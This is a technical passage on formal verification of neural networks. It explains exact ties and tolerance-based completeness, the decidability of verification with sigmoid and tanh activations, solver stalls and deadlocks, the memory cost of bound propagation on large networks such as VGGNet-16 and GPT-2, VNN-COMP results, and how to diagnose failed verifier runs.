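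Comparing two networks can produce exact ties. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) describes how to check whether two networks always agree by querying a single network that contains copies of both. If they do agree, the difference between their outputs is zero everywhere, as in h.

A reader should therefore check what a tool's documentation means by "complete". Boetius and colleagues exclude ties from the completeness proof for their verifier, which bounds probabilities. One of their examples is a fairness rule that requires the ratio of two approval rates to be at least 0.8. If the true ratio is exactly 0.8, the lower bound can approach 0.8 forever without reaching it. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey, defines completeness and termination separately. Under its definitions, a complete method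 never returns "unknown" but may run forever.

### Completeness up to a tolerance

Some verifiers guarantee an answer by allowing a small error, usually written δ. *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019) introduces Charon, a tool that checks robustness properties on one box of inputs at a time. It uses gradient search to look for the input x* at which the correct class has the smallest lead over another class. If the lead at x* is zero or less, Charon reports a counterexample. Otherwise it computes bounds for the box, and if they are too loose for a proof, it splits the box and repeats the process on both parts.

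In this form the procedure may never end, because a gradient search can keep missing a real counterexample even as the boxes shrink. Charon therefore stops as soon as the lead at x* is δ or less. It then always terminates on a bounded input set, provided that every split shrinks the box by at least some fixed factor and that the computed output region shrinks in proportion to the box. Once the output region is small enough, either the whole region satisfies the rule, which gives a proof, or part of it breaks the rule, in which case the actual output at x* is so close to a violation that the lead is below δ.

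A proof from Charon is still exact, but a refutation may not be. Suppose δ is 0.001 and the correct class leads by at least 0.0005 on the whole input set. The network then satisfies the property, yet Charon may return an input as a "δ-counterexample". Relaxing the limit in the property has the opposite effect. A proof that h(x) ≤ 0.001 does not establish that h(x) ≤ 0, but any counterexample to the relaxed property also violates the original.

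Boetius and colleagues recommend tightening the constraint slightly instead. For h this means a limit of −0.001, which a single run of the network refutes. Together with the proof for 0.001, this places the true maximum between −0.001 and 0.001. The user then knows that the original instance is a tie or very close to one, and can decide whether the difference matters.

Anyone who applies a tolerance should state it with the result, because it changes the problem. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that violated a constraint by a small amount. One tool could then prove a property while another reported a counterexample to it, and both answers could count as correct.

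A guarantee of termination also gives no useful bound on the running time. Halving δ may require only one more round of splitting, but that round can double the number of boxes, or multiply it by far more if the network has many inputs.

### Sigmoid, tanh and other smooth activations

With ReLU networks, a user can resolve a tie by splitting on neurons until every piece is linear. The sigmoid, σ(x) = eˣ/(eˣ + 1), and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, are curved, so splitting never makes them exactly linear. If h used two sigmoid neurons instead of ReLUs, linear bounds on each neuron separately would leave a gap on every box, however often the tool split. A tool that detected that the two neurons were identical would finish, but this does not help with ties in general. α,β-CROWN supports such activations in its branch and bound, which can succeed when the property holds with some margin.

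Whether any method could always finish is an open question. A problem is decidable if some algorithm answers every instance correctly in finite time. Isac and colleagues proved that verifying networks with sigmoid, tanh, NLReLU and ReLU activations is decidable if and only if the following theory is decidable:

Th(ℝ, +, −, ·, 0, 1, <, exp)

The theory of the real numbers with exponentiation is the set of all true statements about the real numbers that use addition, subtraction, multiplication, order and the exponential function. The theory is decidable without the exponential function, but whether it remains decidable with it has been an open question since the 1950s, named after the logician Alfred Tarski. NLReLU is a less common activation function, defined as ln(ReLU(x) + 1).

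One direction of the proof translates networks into statements of the theory. The equation y = σ(x), for example, becomes

(exp(x) + 1) · y = exp(x)

so an algorithm for the theory would also decide every verification query. The other direction is harder, because a network only adds its neurons' values and multiplies them by constants, while the theory can multiply two variables. Isac and colleagues get around this by building a logarithm from the activation functions. For x between 0 and 1,

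ln(x) = σ⁻¹(x) − 2 · tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x)

and for x ≥ 1, ln(x) = NLReLU(x − 1). Logarithms turn products into sums, which gives multiplication, and a restricted form of the exponential function follows from the two together. Earlier work in logic had shown that this restricted form is enough.

The second direction needs NLReLU, so the theorem does not show that verifying networks with only sigmoid or only tanh neurons is as hard as Tarski's problem. Only the first direction applies to these networks, so their verification would be decidable if Tarski's question had a positive answer. Earlier work had already shown that verification is decidable for sigmoidal networks with a single hidden layer. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) still lists the status of Tarski's problem as unknown.

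According to *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), exact verification is ∃ℝ-hard for many common non-linear activations. It is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, a problem that is decidable but probably harder than NP-complete ones. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) lists ELU, arctan and the Gaussian among these activations, but not sigmoid or tanh.

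Allowing a small tolerance largely removes the difference from ReLU networks. Bournez and colleagues consider a version in which the verifier must answer "yes" if some output comes within δ of the forbidden region and "no" if every output stays more than 2δ away. In between, either answer is acceptable. They prove that this version is NP-complete for sigmoid, tanh, GELU and most other activations in use, even if no layer has more than six neurons. The worst case is therefore of the same kind as for ReLU networks, and decidability does not depend on Tarski's problem.

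Hankala, Hannula and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern for the separate problem of training in *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR*. They proved that no algorithm can always solve the training problem for networks with sine activations. For sigmoid networks, whether an algorithm can do so depends on an open question about the exponential function.

Questions about ReLU networks can also be undecidable if the network runs in a loop, as a controller does when it repeatedly reads a system's state and acts on it. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) proves that no algorithm can always tell whether such a system will ever reach a given set of states, even if the controlled system is trivial, the weights are whole numbers and there is only one starting state. Bournez and colleagues obtain the same result for a network only four neurons wide that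 repeatedly receives its own output. The question is decidable if it covers a fixed number of steps, so a property about a control loop should state how many steps it covers.

### When the program stops making progress

A procedure that should finish in theory can still stall when it is run as a program. Many verifiers pass part of their work to a solver for linear or mixed integer programs, and they have to wait if the solver stalls. α,β-CROWN, for example, uses a mixed integer formulation on smaller networks and needs the commercial solver Gurobi for certain benchmarks.

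The simplex method is the standard method for solving linear programs. The constraints enclose a region with flat sides, and the method moves from corner to corner, improving the objective, until no neighbouring corner is better. It identifies each corner by the constraints that meet there. In three dimensions, three sides are enough to identify a corner, but four meet at the tip of a square pyramid. Any three of them identify the tip, so it has four possible descriptions. At such a corner, called degenerate, the method can take a step that changes the description without moving. If a series of these steps leads back to an earlier description, the method repeats the series forever, which is known as cycling.

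The mathematician E. M. L. Beale gave a small example in 1955:

maximise 0.75a − 20b + 0.5c − 6d

subject to

0.25a − 8b − c + 9d ≤ 0

0.5a − 12b − 0.5c + 3d ≤ 0

c ≤ 1, with a, b, c and d all at least 0

The best value is 1.25, at a = c = 1 and b = d = 0. Suppose the method starts with all four variables at 0, always brings in the variable that improves the objective fastest, and breaks ties by choosing the lowest-numbered candidate. After six steps, it returns to its first description with the objective still at 0.

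Relaxed ReLU neurons also produce degenerate corners. If an unstable neuron's input z has an upper limit u, three constraints meet at the point where input and output both equal u: the upper limit, the rule that the output is at least z, and the straight line that bounds the output from above. Two constraints are enough to fix a point in the plane. Endless cycling is still rare in practice, because solvers either use selection rules that prevent it or shift the constraints slightly. It is more common for a solver to take many steps without improvement before eventually moving on.

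Marabou's original search could have looped in a similar way. It assigns a value to every variable and repairs broken constraints one at a time. If a ReLU has input −5 and output 3, the search can change the input to 3 or the output to 0. Either change may break a linear constraint, and repairing that constraint may break the ReLU again. To guarantee that the search ends, Marabou counts repairs and splits on any neuron it has repaired too often. By default, Marabou now uses a newer method, Sum-of-Infeasibilities, which reduces the total amount by which the assignment breaks the neurons' constraints.

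Rounding errors can stall a solver as well as produce wrong answers. The simplex method repeatedly divides by numbers taken from the constraints, and dividing by a number close to zero magnifies earlier rounding errors. When Gurobi detects this, it can apply a stricter rule for accepting divisors and print "Markowitz tolerance tightened". In *Solver gets stuck in Root simplex log*, a user reported that Gurobi never got past a problem's first linear program and printed this warning in some runs. The warning suggests numerical trouble but does not prove that the trouble caused the stall.

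That report and those that follow concern optimisation problems other than verification, but a verifier that calls the same solvers can encounter the same behaviour. In *MIP stuck in branch-and-cut in some situations*, the solver logged nothing from 325 seconds until the time limit, although similar problems finished normally. A solver that logs nothing may still be running. In *MIP stopped for a long time in one iteration*, one iteration took almost 8,000 seconds, while most of the others took less than 20. A user who ended the run during that iteration could easily have thought the process was dead.

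Sometimes a process really is doing nothing. In *Gurobi sleeps in the middle of optimization*, a user solving a long sequence of problems on a remote machine found that after a few hours the program stopped making progress but did not exit. When the user killed the program, the stack trace, which lists the function calls in progress, ended inside the call to Gurobi.

Programs that run several processes at once can also deadlock, with each process waiting for something another holds. If worker A has locked a log file and needs a licence, while worker B has the licence and needs the log file, neither can continue. Stijn (2026), in *bug: Deadlock starting capture_output*, reported a deadlock in Pyomo, a Python library for optimisation models. It sometimes occurred when two or more solves started within a short time of each other, and the affected calls to Gurobi remained in their initial state.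 Because such faults depend on timing, the same instance may finish normally on the next attempt.

A time limit inside the program may not end a stalled run. If the verifier checks the clock only between calls to a solver, it cannot act until the current call returns. It can pass a limit on to the solver, but solvers sometimes overrun. *JuMP optimize! call will very rarely violate model's time limit parameters* describes runs with time limits set for both Gurobi and CPLEX, another commercial solver. Overruns of a few seconds were normal, but very rarely a call took several times its limit, on a server with plenty of spare capacity. VNN-COMP terminates every run from outside, so it does not rely on the tools' own clocks.

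Some runs fail with an error message. A 2024 thread in Marabou's public issue tracker concerns queries that returned "error" instead of an answer. Users may not learn the cause from such a message, but they can tell that more time would not have helped.

### How a log separates the cases

A log is most useful if it records the time, the numbers of open and settled cases, and the worst bound among the open ones. The operating system's process monitor also shows whether the processor is busy.

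| Condition | Log | Processor |
|---|---|---|
| Long but finite search | The tool keeps settling cases and the worst bound improves, often slowly | Busy |
| Endless bisection at a tie | The worst bound approaches the limit but never reaches it | Busy |
| Simplex cycling or a long degenerate stretch | The solver's step count rises while its objective stays the same | Busy |
| One very long solver step | No new lines | Busy |
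| Deadlocked or sleeping process | No new lines | Idle |
| Solver that overruns its limit | The solver call continues past its limit | Usually busy |

An endless search and a finite one can produce nearly identical logs for a long time. For h with a limit of 0, the gap between the bound and the limit halves each round, from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 and so on. With a limit of 0.000001, the gap shrinks in almost the same way until the twentieth round, when the proof succeeds. A log therefore cannot prove that a search is endless, but a gap that keeps shrinking towards zero is a good reason to try a slightly relaxed limit or a tool that splits on neurons.

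A log can, however, help predict whether a run will finish in time. In *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) trained models to recognise runs that were likely to time out and stopped them early. This reduced total running time by 64% on average, while the number of certified instances remained comparable.

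## Running out of memory and crashing on large networks

A run can also fail well before its time limit because it needs more memory than the machine has or because the tool cannot process the files. The number of parameters is a poor guide to how much memory a verifier needs. VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, takes up about 0.55 GB at 4 bytes per parameter, so an ordinary laptop can run it. But a straightforward calculation of bounds for its first layer alone would need about 1.9 TB.

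Competition machines have far less memory than that. Ladner and colleagues offered the teams in VNN-COMP 2026 three machines of equal cost: one with a 16 GB graphics processor (GPU), one with a 24 GB GPU, and one without a GPU but with 256 GB of ordinary memory. Ten of the thirteen tools ran on the machine with the 24 GB GPU, and the other three ran on the machine without a GPU. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), the organisers offered the same three machines a year earlier, but PyRAT still ran without a GPU then. A GPU computes bounds much faster, but the 24 GB GPU has less than a tenth of the memory available on the machine without one.

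### The coefficient matrix

The best-placed tools compute linear bounds backwards, from the neurons they want to bound towards the input. The two-input network from the section on search shows what they have to store:

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The output is the sum of the two neurons, so the tool starts with the coefficients (1, 1). It then replaces each ReLU with its upper line, (z + 2)/2, which changes the coefficients to (0.5, 0.5) and adds a constant of 2. Finally it replaces the two z's with x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. The coefficients become (1, 0), which gives the bound x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

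To bound one neuron, the tool stores one row of coefficients at each step, with one entry for each neuron in the layer it has reached. If it bounds many neurons at once, it stores a matrix with one row for each neuron being bounded.

The output layer needs only a few rows, for example one for each wrong class, but the hidden layers need many more. The upper line (z + 2)/2 is valid only because z lies between −2 and 2, and in a deep network the tool must first calculate such a range for every hidden neuron. If it uses the same backward method to calculate these ranges, it needs a matrix for each hidden layer with one row for each neuron in that layer.

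Suppose a layer of 65,536 neurons follows another of the same size. The matrix between them has about 4.3 billion entries and takes 17 GB at 4 bytes each, which is too much for the 16 GB GPU. One such matrix would fit on the 24 GB GPU, but lower and upper bounds generally need separate matrices, which together take 34 GB. If the layers are fully connected, their weights take another 17 GB. In an ACAS Xu network, which has 50 neurons per layer, the same matrix takes 10 KB.

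*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) identifies memory as the bottleneck of α,β-CROWN, because the weights and the coefficient matrices must fit on a single GPU. In its example, the weights alone of a hidden layer with 262,144 neurons and 4,096 inputs take about 4 GB. If a second layer of the same width followed, the coefficient matrix between the two would take 275 GB.

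Tighter bounds need even more memory. α,β-CROWN adjusts the slope of each unstable ReLU's lower line to improve the final bound, rather than fixing the slope in advance. It has to store these slopes and the intermediate results it uses to calculate which way to adjust them. Switching from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers, which α,β-CROWN also supports, doubles the memory each matrix takes up.

### How tools avoid the full matrix

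In a convolutional layer, each neuron depends on only a small patch of the previous layer. In the first layer of VGGNet-16, the patch is 3×3 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so only 27 of the 150,528 entries in each row of the coefficient matrix can be nonzero. A tool can therefore store only the coefficients for each patch without losing precision.

*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) introduced GPUPoly, a verifier that determines which neurons each row can depend on and stores their coefficients as a small dense block. Dense blocks suit GPUs, which apply the same operation to many numbers faster when the numbers are stored next to each other than when they are scattered. In 2026, the developers of nnenum, one of the competition's tools that does not use a GPU, also reduced the memory it needs for convolutions.

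The saving shrinks as the tool moves deeper into the network:

| Neurons to bound in VGGNet-16 | Traced back to | Full matrix | Patches only |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer (3,211,264) | Image (150,528 numbers) | 1.9 TB | 0.35 GB |
| Second layer (3,211,264) | First layer (3,211,264) | 41 TB | 7.4 GB |
| First fully connected layer (4,096) | First layer (3,211,264) | 53 GB | 53 GB |

A neuron in the second layer takes input from a patch of the same width, but from 64 channels instead of three colours, so it has 576 coefficients. A neuron in the fully connected layer depends on the whole picture, so its row has no zeros that the tool could leave out.

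For such layers a tool can divide the work into chunks, because the rows do not depend on one another. The tool can bound 256 of the 4,096 neurons, keep the resulting ranges, delete the matrix and continue with the next 256. Each chunk takes 3.3 GB, compared with 53 GB for all the neurons at once. The bounds are the same, but the tool has to go back through the network 16 times, and if the chunks are very small, much of the GPU stays idle.

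A tool can also save memory by using interval arithmetic for the hidden layers instead of linear bounds carried forward from the input. *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing* (2023) compares the two. For a layer of m neurons in a network with k inputs, interval arithmetic stores 2m numbers and the linear bounds take 2mk. The difference hardly matters in an ACAS Xu network, where it is 100 numbers against 500, but in the first layer of VGGNet-16 it is 26 MB against 3.9 TB.

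Intervals make the bounds looser, however, and the error carries over into the final result even if the tool uses linear bounds for the output. Take an input x in [−1, 1] and two neurons, a = ReLU(x + 2) and b = ReLU(x + 1). Both are active on the whole range, so a = x + 2 and b = x + 1. A neuron in the next layer receives z = a − b, which always equals 1. Intervals give a a range of [1, 3] and b a range of [0, 2], so they allow z to lie anywhere from −1 to 3. The tool now regards this neuron as unstable and relaxes it with the line

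ReLU(z) ≤ 3(z + 1)/4

At z = 1, this allows an output of 1.5, although the neuron returns exactly 1. Branch and bound may also split on the neuron later, creating two cases where one is enough.

CROWN-IBP, a widely used combination, incurs this loss because it uses intervals for the hidden layers and linear bounds for the output. BoxPoly loses less. It uses intervals to identify stable neurons, according to *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026). A stable ReLU needs no relaxation, so a more exact range for it would not improve the final bound, and a tool can run the backward pass only for the neurons that intervals leave undecided. If intervals showed that 90% of the 65,536 neurons in the example above were stable, the remaining rows would take 1.7 GB instead of 17 GB. The saving disappears if the input set is so large that intervals leave nearly every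 neuron undecided.

When a matrix is still too large, a tool can spread it over several GPUs. The paper on α,β-CROWN's memory bottleneck adapts two methods from large-model training. In tensor parallelism, each GPU stores a slice of a layer's weights and computes with only that slice. In fully sharded data parallelism, each GPU also stores part of the weights but collects the rest from the other GPUs when needed. Both methods add communication between GPUs, and neither reduces the total memory required, so the 275 GB matrix would still need at least twelve 24 GB GPUs.

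### Open cases

Branch and bound needs memory for a second purpose, the list of cases that are still open. This list can keep growing for as long as the search runs, so a tool may run out of memory after an hour although its first bounds fitted easily. How quickly it does so depends on what it stores for each case:

| Stored for each open case | One case | One million cases |
|---|---|---|
| Input box, ACAS Xu (5 inputs) | 40 bytes | 40 MB |
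| Bounds on all neurons, ACAS Xu (300 neurons) | 2.4 KB | 2.4 GB |
| Bounds on all neurons, image network (100,000 neurons) | 0.8 MB | 800 GB |

On the image network, 30,000 open cases would fill a 24 GB GPU. A tool can move waiting cases to ordinary memory, but copying them takes time. It can also store only which neurons it has fixed in each case, perhaps a few dozen numbers, and recalculate the bounds when it returns to that case.

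Memory use also depends on the order in which a tool examines cases. Suppose every split produces two open cases. If the tool examines all cases at one level before moving to the next, it holds about a million after 20 levels. If it always continues with the newest case, it holds at most 21 at that depth. The second order saves memory, but it prevents the tool from examining the most suspicious or most difficult cases first.

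GPU tools also process many cases in a batch, and each case needs its own coefficient matrices. If each case takes 50 MB, at most 480 fit in 24 GB. Smaller batches need less memory but leave more of the GPU unused. The developer of Agate, a new entrant in 2026, adjusted the tool for particular benchmarks only by reducing the batch size for large models.

### Zonotopes and star sets

Some tools calculate forwards and enclose all possible values of a layer in a geometric shape. CORA and PyRAT use zonotopes. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines a zonotope by a centre c and a matrix G whose p columns are called generators. It contains every point

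c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … + βₚgₚ, with each β between −1 and 1

Two neurons that always have the same value, somewhere between −1 and 1, form a zonotope with the single generator (1, 1). Both values equal the same coefficient β, so the zonotope preserves the fact that they move together, which two separate intervals would lose.

A linear layer maps one zonotope exactly to another. At an unstable ReLU, the tool approximates the function with a straight line and adds a new generator to cover the possible error. G has one row per neuron and one column per generator, so it gains columns as the tool moves through the network. For a layer of 10,000 neurons, G would take 0.9 GB with 3,072 generators from a CIFAR-10 image and 20,000 from earlier ReLUs.

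Aws Albarghouthi's textbook, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), explains that tools limit the number of generators to stay fast and occasionally remove some of them. To remain sound, a tool must replace what it removes with something at least as large, such as a box, which makes the analysis less precise. For example, replacing the generator (1, 1) with a box lets two neurons each take any value from −1 to 1 independently. Their difference, which was always 0, can then be anything from −2 to 2.

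Memory use depends heavily on how many inputs may change. If all 150,528 numbers in a picture may change, the zonotope starts with 150,528 generators, and the dense matrix for the first layer of VGGNet-16 again takes 1.9 TB. If only one number may change, the zonotope starts with one generator and the matrix takes 13 MB. Only 576 neurons in the first layer take that number as input, so the layer can add at most 576 more generators.

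NNV, n2v and nnenum use star sets, which resemble zonotopes but allow any linear constraints on the β's instead of only a range from −1 to 1. The tool can therefore represent the result of a ReLU exactly by splitting the set in two where the neuron switches. Each part needs its own copy of the matrix and its own constraints, and the number of parts can double with every unstable neuron. The tool can instead keep one set and add a variable and a few constraints for each unstable neuron. This avoids the doubling, but the set becomes looser, and finding a neuron's exact range in it requires solving linear programs.

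NNV starts with the looser sets and uses the exact ones only if the looser sets fail to prove the property. For larger networks, it also offers a method based on conformal prediction, which runs the network on samples and estimates a range that will contain future outputs with a stated probability. This avoids the large matrices, but it gives a statistical guarantee rather than a proof for every input.

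### Failures that have nothing to do with size

A verifier can crash on a large network because it lacks a bounding rule for one of the network's operations, rather than because it runs out of memory. Large networks tend to use more kinds of operation, and the verifier needs a rule for each one that encloses its results for every input in the set. An ordinary program that runs ONNX files only has to calculate the result for one input, so a network that runs there may still be unusable for a verifier.

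The tools differ widely in which networks they accept. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT handle convolutional and recurrent networks, transformers and many activation functions. Bright, from the University of Kent, currently accepts only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs. nnenum gained some support only in 2026 for residual connections, which let a layer's output skip one or more later layers.

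Agate supports most common ONNX operators, but the version its developer submitted could not handle operations whose output shape depends on the input, such as dynamic slicing. Suppose a network calculates a number n and then passes on only the first n entries of a list. If n is 3 for some allowed inputs and 5 for others, the next layer has no fixed number of neurons, and the coefficient matrix has no fixed number of columns.

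Benchmark designers often remove such obstacles before the competition starts, so its results understate how often a network taken straight from an application will fail to load. For example, a learned database index usually consists of several small networks, and the first one's output determines which of the others runs next. Tools have difficulty with this switch or do not support it, so the designers of the NN4Sys benchmark trained one larger network to replace the whole structure. Many tools also accept only fully connected networks, so TLL Verify Bench merges networks with several parallel paths into fully connected ones, whose weight matrices consist largely of zeros. The largest has 67 million parameters for two inputs. Users who start from a deployed network have to make such changes themselves, and any proof they obtain applies to the changed network.

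The property file can also cause failures. Agate's VNN-LIB parser did not support strict inequalities at the time of the competition, so it could not have read the line "(> Y[0] 1.5)" in the first section's example. Ladner and colleagues attribute the incompatible variants of VNN-LIB 1.0 partly to the lack of a standard parser, which meant that each tool had its own. Version 2.0 comes with ready-made parsers for C++, Python, Julia and OCaml. In 2026, most tools could read most of the new files and fell back on the old version when they could not parse something. This was impossible for four benchmarks that existed only in version 2.0.

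Some properties cannot be written in a tool's format. VNN-LIB 1.0 could not relate outputs to inputs, so the LinearizeNN benchmark added a connection that copies the inputs to the output layer. The format also has no sines or cosines, so a benchmark on electrical power grids built these functions into the network itself. Each tool then needed bounding rules for these functions rather than a parser that could read them.

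Licences are another common cause. The seven highest-placed tools in the main track all name a commercial or closed-source licence in their descriptions:

| Tool | Place | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | Gurobi, for certain benchmarks |
| Vibecheck | 2 | Gurobi |
| PyRAT | 3 | CEA licence, free for academic research |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | Gurobi |
| NNV | 5 | MATLAB |
| CORA | 6 | MATLAB |
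| Bright | 7 | Gurobi |

The competition's overview of the tools lists no licence for Vibecheck and Bright, so users should also check each tool's documentation. n2v, which placed eighth, is fully open source and solves its linear programs with the free solver HiGHS.

α,β-CROWN needs Gurobi only for some benchmarks, so an installation without a Gurobi licence can work on one network and fail on another. Gurobi's Python package includes a free licence that accepts only small problems. A user with no other licence may complete all the small tests and see the first error on a larger network, where it is easy to mistake for a lack of memory.

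A hard limit on input dimensions can look like running out of memory. SobolBox's limit of 21,201 inputs comes from the published table of numbers it uses to generate samples, so more memory would not raise it. Most benchmarks in the competition are below this limit, but VGGNet-16 has 150,528 inputs and the Collins Aerospace benchmark has about 1.2 million.

### Results on the largest benchmark networks

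Four tools decided instances of the VGGNet-16 benchmark. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties, Vibecheck 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT 15 each. No tool found a counterexample.

ACT, nnenum, NNV, n2v and SuperSimple are also listed as entrants in the benchmark, but they do not appear in its results. Ladner and colleagues leave out tools that timed out on every instance. A timeout, a runtime error and an "unknown" all receive zero points, so the scores do not show whether any of these tools ran out of memory.

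The 18 properties range from a change to a single pixel to a change to all 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN proved all of them, so the 1.9 TB matrix is avoidable even when the whole picture may change. However, 18 properties are too few to show that the tool could prove robustness for larger changes or for most pictures.

The Collins Aerospace benchmark has the largest input in the competition, but its network has only 1.8 million parameters. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and n2v each found a counterexample in all six instances, and NNV found one in two of them.

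All six properties are false, so no tool had to prove anything. A search for a counterexample runs the network on individual inputs, which take about 5 MB each. A proof would need a full coefficient matrix of 5.8 TB for a layer with as many neurons as the network has inputs. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether these tools could complete a proof for a network with over a million inputs.

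### Transformers

Transformers are harder to bound than convolutional networks of the same size. Their attention layers calculate a score for every pair of input parts (words, or patches of a picture) by multiplying values that both depend on the input, whereas ordinary layers multiply the input only by fixed weights. A softmax function then turns the scores into shares that sum to 1. The multiplication and the softmax each need their own relaxation.

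The number of scores also creates a memory problem. The smallest version of the language model GPT-2 has 124 million parameters. It represents each token (a word or part of a word) by 768 numbers and has 12 attention heads in every layer. For a text of eight tokens, one layer calculates 768 scores from 6,144 numbers, and a full coefficient matrix takes 19 MB. For 1,024 tokens, the longest text that GPT-2 accepts, there are 12.6 million scores and 786,432 numbers, and the matrix takes about 40 TB. The matrix grows with the cube of the text's length, so a method that works on a very short text may not work on one of normal length.

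The transformers in the competition's vision benchmark are far smaller, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers. They classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. The designers deliberately made them shallow and narrow. They also replaced the standard layer normalisation, which rescales each input by its own mean and spread, with batch normalisation, which uses fixed values after training and is therefore linear.

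Each of the 200 properties allows every colour value to change by 1/255. α,β-CROWN proved 123 properties, Vibecheck 111, PyRAT 70, NeuralSAT 63 and n2v 20. ACT reported proofs of all 200, but these still need the confirmation called for in the section on search. Most tools left at least 89 properties undecided after 100 seconds on each, even though the networks have less than a thousandth of VGGNet-16's parameters.

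Researchers who work with larger language models usually give up completeness, and some also give up strict soundness. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* uses CORA's zonotopes, which are sound but incomplete.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) goes further and examines the full 124-million-parameter GPT-2. It checks whether the model's highest-scoring next token keeps the highest score among all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary when the input changes by at most ε. Calculating how every token's score responds to the input would take too many computing resources, so the method builds a zonotope for a limited number of scores and bounds the rest using a general limit on how fast scores can change.

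The method then multiplies the estimated error by a safety factor chosen by experiment, without a proof that it is large enough. At ε = 0.002, the method certified 54% of 50 samples with a factor of 1.5 and 40% with a factor of 2. With a factor of 2, the experiments found no incorrect certificate among 150 combinations of sample and ε. This supports the larger factor on these samples, but the method is not sound by the definition in the first section, because nothing rules out an incorrect certificate on another text.

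Proofs that hold strictly for language models of this size are still a research aim. NeuralSAT's developers address it in *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 preprint that Ladner and colleagues cite. According to its subtitle, the work is a step "towards an abstract domain for verifying large GPT models". An abstract domain is a family of enclosing shapes, such as boxes or zonotopes, with the rules for passing them through a network.

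## Diagnosing a failed run and planning the next one

A run that ends without an answer still leaves evidence of what stopped it, but noting only "timeout" discards that evidence. Reading the record of the failed run, guessing the cause and choosing the next run to test that guess usually takes less time than doubling the time limit and trying again. A longer limit does not help with an exact tie, a deadlock or a matrix that does not fit in memory.

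### What to record

The first things to check are the answer the tool printed, the stage it had reached and what ended the run. When a machine runs out of main memory, the operating system often kills the process before it can print a message, so the results file may be empty or contain only a generic error. The exit code and the system log usually show the cause.

The next figure to check is the best bound, usually a lower bound on the margin, which must reach zero for a proof. During a search, this is the lowest bound among the open cases, and its values over time are more useful than the final value alone. It helps to compare the bound with the smallest margin that the attack found on a real input, because the true minimum lies between them. If the bound is −0.3 and the attack margin is 0.01, the property may well be false, but if the attack margin is 4, loose bounds are the more likely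 problem.

The numbers of open and settled subproblems show whether the search is settling them faster than it creates new ones. Peak memory should be recorded separately for the GPU and for main memory, with the time of each peak.

Kaulen and colleagues trained models on such measurements to recognise runs that would time out. For α,β-CROWN, the most informative measurements were the total number of cases, the number the tool had already bounded and the current lower bound. The number of unstable neurons added little, probably because no run had time to explore its whole tree. Early in a run, the models relied more on the initial bounds and the attack margin.

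### Reading the record

If the bound was still rising when the run ended, the user can estimate how much longer the run needed. In the earlier example with 20 copies of a small network, each unit of improvement tripled the number of cases, so the bound improved with the logarithm of the time. Suppose a bound rises by 0.1 each time the elapsed time doubles and stands at −0.2 after 600 seconds. It needs two more doublings to reach zero, or 40 minutes in total. If it stands at −2, it needs 20 more doublings, or about 20 years.

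Such estimates are rough, and although they can distinguish a 40-minute run from a 20-year one, they may not distinguish it from a two-hour one. Kaulen and colleagues also tried to predict exact running times from the first ten seconds of a run, and concluded that the predictions did not generalise well enough for practical use.

The search may be settling many cases even when the bound is flat, because the bound depends only on the worst case still open. To check this, one can add up the settled cases, counting each case settled after d splits as 1/2^d. A case settled after one split counts as a half, a case settled after ten splits counts as about a thousandth, and the total reaches 1 when the proof is complete. If the total rises while the bound stays flat, the search is making progress and a difficult region remains. If neither moves, more time with the same settings is unlikely to help.

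A run that fails within seconds probably failed before the search began. A good test is to shrink the input set to a single point, for example by setting ε to 0. Each neuron then has only one possible value, so a working installation should answer almost immediately. If the tool fails again while using little memory, the likely cause is an unsupported operation, the property file or the licence. If it succeeds, the next step is to raise ε in steps until the failure returns. The same test exposes a property that someone forgot to negate, because the tool will print "sat" for a point where the rule holds.

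| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" after a few seconds | The method has no search, or a setting turned it off | Run the same instance with branch and bound |
| Bound still rising at the limit | Finite search that needs more time | Estimate the time needed, and extend the limit only if the estimate is affordable |
| Bound flat, open cases multiplying | Loose relaxation or unhelpful splits | Keep the limit and change the splitting rule, the bounding method or the tool |
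| Gap to zero keeps halving but never closes | Exact tie | Relax the property's limit slightly |
| Attack margin just above zero | The property may be false | Run a longer attack from more starting points |
| Memory peaks at once, then the run dies | Coefficient matrix too large | Reduce the batch size or bound fewer neurons at a time |
| Memory grows steadily, then the run dies | Too many stored open cases | Store less for each case or search depth first |
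| Immediate error, little memory in use | Unsupported operation, file or licence | Set ε to 0, then try a very small network |
| No new log lines, processor busy | One long solver call | Turn on the solver's own log |
| No new log lines, processor idle | Deadlock or sleeping process | Save the stack trace and rerun with one worker |

Each test should change one thing. If a user gets an answer after both changing the splitting rule and doubling the limit, they won't know which change to apply to the other 200 unfinished instances.

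### Attack, cheap bounds, complete search

Most tools apply their methods in order of cost. An early stage that takes c seconds per instance and decides a share p of the instances saves time if

c < p × t

where t is the time that later stages would have spent on each of those instances. An attack that takes one second and decides 5% of the instances therefore pays for itself if each of them would otherwise have taken more than 20 seconds.

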